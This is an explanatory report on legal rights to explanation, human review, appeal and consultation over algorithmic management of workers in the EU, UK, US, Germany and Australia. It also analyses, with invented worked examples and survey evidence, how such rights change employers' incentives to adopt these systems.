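The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies normally have a month to respond to a request. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a credit check on an Austrian phone customer. It held that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied in terms the person can understand, and that providing a formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could show how different data would have changed the result.

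For the picker in the earlier invented example, such an explanation would be that the software counted the minutes when a truck blocked her aisle as working time, and that she would have met her quota if it had excluded them. She could contest that immediately, but a statement that the system "considers pace, accuracy and other factors" would give her nothing to dispute.

In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each because their systems scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results, according to OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026). The authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024, so the first fine evidently did not solve the problem.

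Few workers seem to ask for their data unless someone organises the requests. The 258 British Uber drivers whose records Binns and colleagues analysed had the help of a campaign group, as did the French drivers behind the largest European case so far.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

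Employers can get around the article by having a person click "confirm". The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a loan, and the scoring company argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew heavily on it. OnLabor infers that an employer who merely approves a system's ranking of candidates for promotion may be breaking the law.

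The same reasoning could apply to the pace tracker. If supervisors confirm nearly every draft, the software arguably makes the decision when it writes the draft. The decision must also have a significant effect on the worker. Dismissal clearly qualifies, but a single low call score or awkward shift probably does not, even though many together could lead to a worker losing her bonus or job.

In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 to work. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivation of several drivers accused of fraud, but the court found the review merely symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about how the system had reached its conclusions.

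A much larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, and deactivated others whose customer ratings were too low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch authority also found Uber had told drivers too little about automated decisions, and that Uber has since stopped the violations.

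Uber has appealed. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that a computer never permanently deactivated a driver. The authority disputes the second claim. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and excludes temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income.

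The case also shows how slowly an individual right can work. French drivers complained in 2020 about incidents that began in 2018, and the fine came six years later. The fine would go to the state, so drivers who want compensation need a separate lawsuit, which a Swiss digital-rights group is now preparing.

Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has since loosened Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, offer human intervention and provide a way to contest the result. Protection under British law therefore depends more on whether the human review is genuine.

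### How to tell real review from rubber-stamping

California's privacy regulations contain the most practical definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds that the people who oversee a platform's systems must be protected from dismissal or discipline for overriding them.

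A company can meet all of these conditions on paper, so an assessor also needs to know what reviewers actually do. The most common figure, the share of decisions they overturn, can mislead. In this invented example, software drafts 1,000 warnings a month at each of two warehouses, and 100 of the drafts at each are wrong:

| | Drafts cancelled | Wrong drafts among them | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
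| Supervisor A reads the drafts | 30 | 30 | 30% |
| Supervisor B cancels at random | 30 | 3 | 3% |

Both supervisors cancel 3% of drafts, but only A reviews them, and even A misses most of the errors. The share of errors caught shows how well review works, but the employer's ordinary records don't contain it.

An auditor can estimate how often human reviewers catch the software's errors by planting draft warnings with known errors, such as a warning for a shift when a truck blocked the aisle, and counting how many the reviewers cancel. No worker needs to receive a real warning. The auditor can also give experienced supervisors a sample of real cases without the software's recommendations. If they would discipline far fewer people than the usual reviewers do, the usual reviewers are probably deferring to the software.

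Some signs that a human review is a formality are visible without an experiment. A supervisor who confirms 40 drafts in 20 minutes spends an average of 30 seconds on each, too little to look up what happened in the aisle. Other warning signs are that the reviewer never contacts the worker, that managers question reviewers who cancel often, and that appeals go back to the person who confirmed the decision. A reviewer who has overturned nothing in thousands of cases is probably approving decisions without checking them, unless the software almost never makes mistakes.

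Reversals on appeal are even harder to interpret, because the people who appeal are not typical of everyone affected. Suppose 1,000 drivers lose their accounts, 100 appeal and 50 win. The error rate across all 1,000 decisions could be as low as 5% if everyone with a good case appealed, or much higher if many of them didn't.

### Appeals against deactivation

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a survey of platform workers in Texas by their organisation, Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third had lost access to an app at least once, and the company later cleared nearly half of those workers, or about 15% of all respondents. Human Rights Watch campaigns for these workers, and its survey may not represent all platform workers in Texas, but the reversals do suggest that careful review would overturn many deactivations.

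A worker who wins her appeal may still have lost weeks of income, so whether she can keep working during the review matters as much as the review itself. Seattle addressed this in an ordinance that took effect in January 2025. App companies must normally give 14 days' notice before deactivating a worker, share the records behind the decision and answer her challenge. They can deactivate her immediately for egregious misconduct. This exception is necessary because a city can hardly require a company to keep sending passengers to a driver accused of assault, but it also gives companies a reason to label ordinary disputes as egregious misconduct.

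In both cases the company reviews its own decision. Since February 2025, many platform workers in Australia have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation before an outside body, the Fair Work Commission, which is the national employment tribunal. They must have worked regularly for the platform for at least six months and earn less than a set amount. The commission can order the platform to restore the account and make up lost pay.

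### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work combines several of these rights. A platform must inform workers about its automated systems, and only a person may decide to suspend or terminate an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct the decision or compensate her. It must also change the system, or stop using it, to prevent the error from recurring. This last duty is unusual, and it is valuable because one successful complaint can also protect other workers.

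The rights to an explanation and to review also cover genuinely self-employed people. This matters because platforms treat most of the roughly 43 million people who work through them in the EU as freelancers.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

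A directive generally binds governments, so a courier can't yet enforce it against a private platform if her country has missed the deadline for writing it into national law. She still has her rights under the GDPR. The Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for passing its whistleblower law late.

Subcontracting could weaken the directive even after countries adopt it. In German food delivery, many couriers work for a subcontractor while the platform's app directs them, so each company can blame the other for a decision. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has proposed making platforms employ couriers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the proposal.

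The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted its first convention on platform work in June 2026, and this may lead other countries to introduce similar rights. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so workers cannot yet rely on it in court.

### Opting out in California

California's individual right to refuse automated decisions is weaker than it sounds. Under regulations from the state's privacy agency, larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay, work assignment and dismissal, must notify people beforehand and let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there are no figures yet on how many workers will opt out.

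The regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer with real human involvement, as defined above, doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. Other employers can avoid offering the opt-out by letting workers appeal to a person who has the power to overturn the decision. They also don't have to offer it for hiring, work assignment or pay decisions if the system works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The opt-out may therefore mostly encourage employers to provide an appeal.

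Individual refusal also works poorly with some systems. If software schedules 30 people and one of them opts out, a supervisor can schedule her by hand, but she will get only the shifts the software didn't give to anyone else. The only picker to refuse a tracker may also attract suspicion. Some of these problems disappear when a whole workforce decides together.

California's legislature tried to go further with SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it was too broad and overlapped with the privacy regulations. Supporters introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026, so employers relying on the veto would need to check the new bill's status. Separate state regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that employers are liable for discrimination through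 automated systems, but they don't give workers a general right to appeal.

### Being consulted

Consultation lets workers object before a system is in use, when it is easiest to change. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform must consult workers' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes an automated system. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must also pay for an expert to advise the representatives. The platform can still go ahead over their objections.

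In conventional workplaces, the EU's AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most AI used to recruit, assign tasks to, monitor or evaluate workers. National Law Review reports that an amendment has postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most of the duties fall on the companies that supply the systems, which must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. OnLabor notes that it is not yet clear what this requires.

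A system that only prepares a human decision can be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people. Scoring a worker's performance is a form of profiling, so software that drafts warnings based on such scores is not exempt. A simple pace tracker might still fall outside the category, because it may not count as AI.

The GDPR covers the tracker whether or not it is AI, but the regulation protects personal data rather than working conditions. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets. In a German case that supports their point, Lower Saxony's data protection authority had prohibited Amazon from continuously recording pickers' performance at a warehouse in Winsen. An administrative court in Hanover overturned the order in February 2023, accepting that Amazon needed the data to run the warehouse.

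The Commission has promised to address algorithmic management in all sectors through a Quality Jobs Act. It had not proposed the act by 30 November 2026, when Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments, independent human review and the suspension of harmful systems. They also want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of systems, because workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed.

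### Co-determination in Germany

German works councils have had a stronger right since 1972. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to reach agreement with the works council before introducing or using technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule covers a scanner that records who scanned each item, even if the employer bought it only to track stock.

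If the two sides can't agree, either can call in a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whose vote breaks a tie. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement. An employer who switches the system on without an agreement or a board decision can face a court order to switch it off. The works council can therefore delay a system and bargain over the details, but it can't block one permanently. It might accept a pace tracker on condition that supervisors see only team averages, that the software deletes individual records after a week, or that nobody uses the records for discipline.

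The right applies only in workplaces with a works council, and fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have one. It also covers only devices that let the employer monitor staff. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

### Safety inspections in New South Wales

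New South Wales has instead added algorithmic management to its workplace safety law. Businesses must ensure that digital systems that allocate work don't endanger workers' health, for example through excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or intrusive monitoring. The law covers ordinary software as well as AI, so a supplier can't avoid it by building a system that uses fixed rules.

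The law also lets union officials who hold a safety entry permit inspect a system when they suspect a breach. This could be more useful than an individual explanation, since an official can look at the targets and records of everyone on a site. Employers opposed this power because of legitimate concerns about customers' data and trade secrets. A worker can't use the law to overturn a particular warning, but it does address harm from a quota that is too high for everyone. An accurate explanation would leave that quota in place.

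### What American union contracts contain

Most American workers have no works council and no general legal right to an explanation, so unions negotiate these rights contract by contract. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025 for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). He found that 38% reported at least one clause on automated management or monitoring. The most common clause, reported by 23%, requires the employer to notify workers. A right to an explanation of how the employer uses the data was reported by 18%, and a right to correct the data by 12%.

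Another 42% didn't know whether their contract had such a clause, and about 20% said it had none. If members' reports are accurate, the share with a clause could be anywhere between 38% and 80%, so the figures don't establish Equitable Growth's claim that a majority of members lack these protections. The survey does show that most members don't know of a clause they could use. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so the 38% who reported a clause amount to roughly 4% of the workforce.

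Across the nine industries with data on both monitoring and clauses, clauses were slightly less common where monitoring was more common. Retail workers, for instance, were often monitored but seldom reported a clause. Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have one, as were unions that had invited members to bargaining sessions. Members with older contracts were also more likely to report a clause (51% for contracts from 2021 or earlier, compared with 36% for those from 2024 or 2025), so unions are not simply adding these clauses as the technology spreads.

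Members who reported clauses were more likely to say that they understood the tools and had a say over technology at work. Causation may run the other way, because members who follow workplace technology closely are also more likely to have read the contract. Rights to notice, explanation and correction were associated with a greater sense of influence, but the right to dispute a decision was not. Perhaps disputes come too late to change how the system works, or seldom succeed. The survey didn't ask how often members had used any of these rights.

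### Outright bans

A ban can protect even workers who don't know their rights or don't dare to use them. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban applies even though the employment rules have been postponed. Many British call centres apparently score agents' moods from their voices, which would be illegal in an EU country. An employer there could keep much of the pressure on agents by switching to software that analyses only transcripts, which the ban doesn't cover because text isn't biometric data. Drowsiness alarms in trucks also remain legal because the Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion.

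The Platform Work Directive's ban is wider. Platforms may not process any data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, read her private conversations, or collect data while she isn't working. They also may not use data to predict whether she will join a union or a strike. A 2020 ruling in Bologna shows why legislators cared about this. The court found that Deliveroo's system reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

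Bans work best on practices that are harmful in almost every use. A ban on measuring speed would also prevent an employer from noticing that a picker had passed a safe daily limit.

### Why workers hold back

One reason is ignorance, as the 42% in the union survey suggests, and another is fear. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. Drivers who are afraid to refuse an unsafe ride are unlikely to file a complaint against the company. California's quota law tries to counter this fear by presuming retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of her asking for her data.

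Many complaints also aren't worth the worker's time. In an invented example, a call-centre agent loses a £40 bonus because the software misread a regional accent. An appeal would take her three hours, which she values at £12 each, and she has a 50% chance of winning. She would spend £36 of her time to gain £20 on average, so she doesn't appeal. If the same error cost 300 agents £40 each, the company would keep £12,000 and might never receive a complaint.

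A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a system is accurate. A regulator or works council should ask for the number of automated decisions, the share that workers contested, the share reversed, and how long each review took, broken down by type of decision. It should also ask whether the employer corrected the same mistake for everyone else it affected. A union can pursue the £12,000 in a single grievance if its contract lets it see all 300 scores.

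## How these rights change employers' reasons to adopt

Giving workers a right to contest or refuse an algorithmic management system can make the system more profitable to adopt, because the right can reduce distrust that costs the employer money. The right also has costs of its own, which might lead fewer employers to adopt such systems.

### The employer's sum

An employer who cares only about profit will adopt a system if

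gain > cost of the software + loss from distrust and quitting + cost of challenges

The next table applies this condition to invented figures, in dollars per worker per year. The right to contest costs $30 in reviews and corrections. When workers can refuse individually, 30% opt out, so the employer gets only 70% of the gain.

| | Gain | Software | Distrust | Challenges | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
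| **High distrust** | | | | | |
| No rights | 900 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| Right to contest | 900 | 200 | 250 | 30 | 420 |
| 30% refuse | 630 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 330 |
| **Low distrust** | | | | | |
| No rights | 900 | 200 | 50 | 0 | 650 |
| Right to contest | 900 | 200 | 50 | 30 | 620 |
| 30% refuse | 630 | 200 | 50 | 0 | 380 |

Both rights make the system more profitable when distrust is high and less profitable when it is low, because then there is no loss from distrust for them to reduce. The right to contest pays for itself if it reduces the cost of distrust by more than $30. The right to refuse has to reduce that cost by $270 to break even, because the employer loses that much of the gain when workers opt out. A small rise in refusals would erase its advantage in the first half of the table. If 35% of workers refused instead of 30%, the net would fall to $285, below the result with no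 rights. The net would fall further if most of the gain came from speeding up the slowest workers and they were the ones who refused.

The employer adopts the system in all six cases because the net result is positive in each. Rights change the decision only for employers near the break-even point. If the gain is $500 and distrust is high, the system loses $100 per worker without rights but earns $20 with a right to contest, so the right leads the employer to adopt it. If the gain is $270 and distrust is low, the system earns $20 without rights but loses $10 with a right to contest, so the right leads the employer not to adopt it.

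The cost of distrust depends largely on how hard workers are to replace. In the earlier turnover example, replacing a worker costs $5,000, so eight extra resignations a year among 100 workers cost $400 per worker. If replacing someone costs $1,000, the same resignations cost only $80 per worker. Rights are therefore most likely to discourage adoption in jobs that are quick to learn, where workers have little bargaining power and employers have little reason to offer them these rights voluntarily.

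An employer may need a law to introduce a right to contest, even when the right can raise profit from $300 to $420, because workers have to believe the promise. An employer can promise never to use scan records for discipline, but it could still use them after a bad quarter or a change of management. A law or a signed agreement makes the promise harder to break. Employers' own safeguards are often weaker. In the OECD survey of managers, nearly 90% said their firm had at least one measure to govern these tools, but the most common was guidelines, which a firm can usually rewrite.

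When deciding whether to adopt a system, an employer counts only its own costs. A worker's stress or sore shoulder affects that decision only if she quits, works less or makes a claim. A right may therefore be working as intended if it lowers adoption, and workers may still be worse off than they would be with no system at all even if a right raises it.

### A model of monitoring with employee representatives

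The most thorough study of this question is *Contested Transparency*, the 2023 paper by Belloc and colleagues. In their model, an employer sets a wage and decides whether to buy a digital monitoring system. A worker then chooses how much effort to make. More effort makes good output more likely. If output is poor and the employer notices, the worker is out of a job and gets only her outside option. The effort she chooses is

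effort = α × μ × (wage − outside option) ÷ δ

Here α is how much effort improves the chance of good output, μ is the chance that the employer notices poor work, and δ is how burdensome the worker finds effort. Monitoring raises α by helping managers organise the work better and μ by making the threat of dismissal more credible, but it also raises δ by making workers less committed.

Employee representatives weaken each of these effects by negotiating limits on what the employer may do with the data. If managers can't use individual records for dismissals, monitoring disciplines workers less. If the software deletes records after a week, managers learn less from them. Workers also resent the system less under such limits, but the employer has to spend time and money on bargaining.

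The invented values below show why the overall effect can go either way. The last column, α × μ ÷ δ, is the effort per dollar of wage above the outside option.

| | α | μ | δ | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Workers resent monitoring, no representatives | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Workers resent monitoring, representatives | 1.05 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| Workers hardly mind, no representatives | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
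| Workers hardly mind, representatives | 1.05 | 0.7 | 1.02 | 0.72 |

Monitoring lowers effort where workers resent it, unless their representatives have negotiated limits. If workers hardly mind being monitored, those limits only reduce the employer's gain. The adoption calculation showed the same pattern, but it assumed the gain stayed at $900 under a right to contest, whereas in the model limits on data use also reduce the gain. With high distrust, the right to contest would leave the employer worse off if it cut the gain by more than $120.

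Effort alone doesn't settle the decision, because the employer also adjusts the wage. Representatives make monitoring more attractive if

change in expected output − change in expected wages ≥ extra cost of bargaining

where each change compares monitoring with representatives to monitoring without them. Belloc and colleagues conclude that theory can't determine which side is larger, so they turn to data.

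### What the European data show

The data come from the 2019 European Company Survey, which surveyed managers at more than 21,000 workplaces with at least ten employees. About 25% of these workplaces had a union, a works council or another official body representing staff, and about 27% used data analytics to monitor employee performance.

Belloc and colleagues found that monitoring was 9.1 percentage points more common in workplaces with representatives, after adjusting for country and industry. Much of that gap arose because large workplaces are more likely to have both representatives and monitoring. The gap fell to 3.6 points after they also adjusted for other factors, including size, age, type of workforce and competition. Workplaces with representatives were also about 3 points more likely to have expanded their use of monitoring in the previous three years.

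The link may arise because staff who organise are harder to manage, so their employers monitor them more. Belloc and colleagues therefore also adjusted for recent strikes and for managers' reports of a bad working climate, and the link remained. But these are rough measures of conflict, and an employer may start monitoring before any strike.

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used laws that let staff demand representation once a firm reaches a certain size, such as 15 employees in Italy or 50 in France. Workplaces just above the threshold should otherwise resemble those just below it. Among workplaces within four employees of the threshold, those above it were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have representatives and 4.6 points more likely to use digital monitoring. Both differences are statistically significant.

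The jumps in representation and monitoring at the threshold are equal. If the threshold affects monitoring only by creating representation, practically every workplace that gained representatives because of it must have started monitoring as a result. That is hard to believe when the ordinary comparison found a gap of 3.6 points. Both estimates are imprecise, so chance may have made the jump in monitoring too large. Other legal duties may also begin at the same size and could encourage firms to manage their staff more formally.

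The checks only partly support the finding. At four false thresholds, where no law changes, the researchers found no significant jump in monitoring. But those samples were small, and at one false threshold the estimate was 5.6 points, larger than at the real one. The jump at the real threshold was no longer significant when they looked only at workplaces within three employees of it, or only at single-site firms.

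The threshold test also leaves out Germany and Austria, because workers there can demand a works council once there are five employees, and the survey starts at ten. These are two of the three countries that Belloc and colleagues give as examples where a works council must approve monitoring technology, so the test mostly covers weaker rights to information and consultation. But the researchers repeated the ordinary comparison for countries with special rights over monitoring and report similar results.

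A yes-or-no question about data analytics also can't show how strictly an employer monitors people. A dashboard of team averages and a tracker that drafts warnings both count as monitoring. Representatives might make analytics more common while making each system less strict, which would fit both the model and the data. The survey also collected all its data at one time and predates scoring based on language models.

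In another version of the paper, Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023) call the positive link "unexpected". They built their explanation to fit the finding, so the finding doesn't count as a successful prediction. More recent research has at least found the same pattern. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports that unionised workplaces often have higher exposure to algorithmic management, and the AIM-WORK survey shows a slight difference in the same direction.

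An exploratory part of the study offers some support for the explanation itself. Monitoring was linked to more small improvements in how the work is done, but by very different amounts:

| Workplace | Increase linked to monitoring |
|---|---|
| Mostly familiar problems, no representatives | 11.7 points |
| Many unfamiliar problems, no representatives | 3.9 points |
| Many unfamiliar problems, representatives | 9.9 points |

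Workers who solve unfamiliar problems have the most ideas to hide from managers, as the phone-factory workers hid their faster methods. They may be more willing to share those ideas when they have representatives. Innovative firms may also buy more software of every kind, but that wouldn't readily explain why representation matters mainly in these firms.

### The hold-up argument

In the model, bargaining is just an extra cost. Economists who worry about vetoes have in mind a more serious problem called hold-up. Once a firm has spent money it can't recover, the other side can threaten to block the project and demand a share of the returns. A firm that expects this may not invest at all.

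Suppose, with invented numbers, that a custom-built tracker costs $200 per worker up front and then brings in $300 after all other costs. If the employer and the works council bargain before the purchase, they have $100 to divide, and an equal split leaves the employer $50 ahead. If the council can stop the tracker after the purchase, the $200 is already spent and they bargain over the full $300. An equal split then gives the employer $150, which is $50 less than it spent, so it would have done better not to buy the tracker.

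The timing of the veto therefore matters. Under German co-determination, the employer bargains with the works council before doing most of the spending, and a conciliation board can break a deadlock. The risk returns if the employer signs a contract before talking to the council, or if every update reopens the deal. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, warns that a poor agreement can lock a company into terms that are hard to uphold. It recommends writing agreements for categories of AI use instead of named products, because products get replaced.

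Hold-up should also matter less for software rented by the month than for a production line, because the firm can cancel the subscription. It can't recover what it spent on training and integration, but those costs are usually a smaller share of the project than machinery is in a factory.

Belloc and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Presidente found that labour-friendly institutions encourage automation, especially in industries where firms sink large sums into investments and are vulnerable to hold-up. This makes sense if machines make a firm less dependent on people who could hold it up. A strong veto over monitoring might therefore lead employers to invest in replacing workers instead of tracking them.

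### German works councils and new technology

Germany is the best place to look for evidence that these rights discourage adoption, since its works councils have some of the strongest. In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey in which managers rated their workplace's digital equipment. Managers at workplaces with a works council reported less of it than those at comparable workplaces without one. The difference was statistically significant but only about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Where many jobs were physically demanding, works councils were instead linked to more digital equipment, perhaps because staff welcomed technology that reduced the physical strain.

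This partly contradicts the European result, but the two studies covered different things. The German survey covered digital technology in general, so it can't show whether councils kept out monitoring. A 2023 study by Grund, Sliwka and Titz is a closer match. It found that works councils made it easier to introduce formal performance evaluations and feedback interviews, and that they increased job satisfaction. Such evaluations and interviews are older ways of monitoring people, but they raise the same question of whether staff trust the employer with the results.

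Works councils may also increase the gain from a technology. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) linked data on industrial robots to individual employment records. When robots arrived, existing workers were less likely to lose their jobs in plants with a works council. ZEW, the German research institute that published the study, reports in its summary, *Technologisation*, that productivity gains from robots were also higher in those plants. Schlenker attributes this to councils making sure that the firm buys suitable robots and trains people to use them. These findings may not carry over to algorithmic management, because the data cover 2015 to 2018 and workers object less to a robot that lifts car doors than to software that ranks them. Still, the adoption sum may be too pessimistic in assuming that rights can only reduce the gain.

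The newest German survey shows that co-determination hasn't stopped AI from spreading. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) covers 385 companies surveyed in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with works councils. The share using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62%. The share using or piloting it in human resources rose from 18% to 25%, but only from 16% to 17% among the 160 companies surveyed both times. Much of the apparent growth in human resources may therefore come from a change in which companies took part.

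About half of the works councils in the survey were regularly involved in introducing new technology. The others had to fight to use rights they already formally had, typically over how long a pilot could last, whether they could bring in an expert, and what the employer could do with performance data. Employees accepted AI more readily where the council was involved, but involvement may not be the reason, since companies with good labour relations may both involve the council and have more trusting staff. Because every company surveyed had a works council, the survey can't show whether adoption would have been faster without one.

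### What managers give as their reasons

In all six countries the OECD surveyed, managers whose firms have no algorithmic management tools most often gave high cost as the reason. In France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan, staff resistance came second and concern for workers third. In the United States, a lack of skills came second.

These answers fit the adoption calculation, in which software costs and distrust count most against adopting. They don't show whether rights increase or reduce staff resistance. A manager in Germany who cites resistance might mean that the works council would object, or that staff would object because they didn't trust the council to protect them. The American ranking also comes from an unusual minority, the firms without any tools, since nine in ten firms there already have at least one.

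Consultation might reduce resistance by improving the system itself. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested this at three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, and the researcher changed its settings in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design the system and agreed on a version that they believed would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

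The result shows that such an agreement is possible, which matters because negotiators often assume that every improvement for workers reduces the employer's output. But three firms from one industry in one country are a very small sample, and Milanez says further research needs more participants, sectors and countries. The participants also judged a simulation, so nobody's bonus or job was at stake, and the firms didn't have to test whether output held up over a year of using the agreed system. German firms with works councils are used to this kind of negotiation, so firms without them might find it harder to reach a deal.

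### How employers avoid the rights

An employer can also comply with a right only on paper. Suppose a sham review, in which a supervisor clicks "confirm" without reading, costs $2 per worker a year, and a proper review costs $30. If distrust is low, the employer earns $648 with the sham review and $620 with the proper one. If distrust is high and workers see through the sham, it earns $298 with the sham review and $420 with the proper one. Regulators should look for sham reviews first where workers are easy to replace, because employers there save money with them and lose little goodwill. The Dutch case against Uber shows that sham reviews can happen on a large scale, but there seems to be no estimate of how common they are.

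Consultation can also be nominal. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms in the OECD's survey say they consult workers about these tools, but that they mainly consult managers. Managers who will use a system to supervise workers are unlikely to raise the same objections as those workers.

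A second method is to keep a tool outside the legal definition. In *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, Kalff and Simbeck (2026) used interviews, group discussions and a survey of 410 people to study AI in German personnel departments. They report that companies played down AI features to avoid scrutiny by works councils and moved some functions out of the councils' reach. A tool labelled ordinary software is still subject to German co-determination, but the label can spare the company awkward questions and having to pay for the outside expert a works council can hire when a company introduces AI. In the survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 28% of works council members said they disagreed with management about what counts as AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Some of these disputes are surely honest, because the boundary is unclear.

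New York City's hiring law leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it applies to them. It requires a yearly bias audit, with published results, for automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found very few of these audits on employers' websites. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. Requiring every large employer to state which tools it uses, and why it considers any of them exempt, would make low compliance much easier to detect.

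The employer's most drastic response is to drop both the tool and the jobs it would manage. Suppose it could earn $400 per worker by automating the work or giving it to a contractor. In the first half of the adoption table, it would replace its staff if they had no rights ($300) or an individual right to refuse ($330), but keep them if they had a right to contest ($420). With low distrust, it would replace them only under individual refusal, because $380 is less than $400. Whether a right protects or endangers jobs can therefore depend on whether it raises or lowers the value of managing people with software.

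The evidence on how these rights affect adoption is indirect. Presidente's finding suggests that strong labour institutions can speed up automation. Belloc and colleagues, however, cite their own earlier research linking worker representation both to more advanced technology and to jobs that are harder to automate. Outsourcing is probably the more immediate risk, since a firm can contract work out faster than it can automate it. A law can reduce this risk by giving the contractor's workers the same rights against whoever runs the software.

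### When AI managers become cheap

If high cost is the main reason firms don't adopt, falling prices should matter a great deal. OECD's *AI and work* predicts that falling costs will contribute to a rapid spread of AI. Suppose the price of the software in the adoption sum drops from $200 to $50. The net gain per worker then rises by $150 in every case, so a right to contest is still worth $120 to an employer facing high distrust and still costs $30 to one facing low distrust. But more firms would adopt, because the system pays at a smaller gain. With high distrust, the gain per worker needed to break even falls from $600 to $450 without rights, and from $480 to $330 with a right to contest.

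When software was expensive, employers had little reason to buy systems with a small benefit, however those systems treated workers. Once software is nearly free, an employer may install a tracker that raises output only slightly. Distrust and legal rights then become the main restraints. In the invented case without rights, distrust accounts for two-thirds of the employer's costs when the software costs $200 and almost nine-tenths when it costs $50. Cheap tools will also reach more small firms, which are less likely to have representatives who could negotiate over them.

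AI could make each challenge cheaper for employers to handle, but it could also lead more workers to bring one. An employer could use it to collect the records for a review and draft an explanation, which might cut the $30 cost substantially. The call-centre agent in an earlier example gave up on a £40 bonus because an appeal would have taken three hours. If an AI assistant reduced that to 15 minutes, appealing would be well worth her time, and 299 colleagues might appeal too. The employer would then have a good reason to correct the scoring error for everyone.

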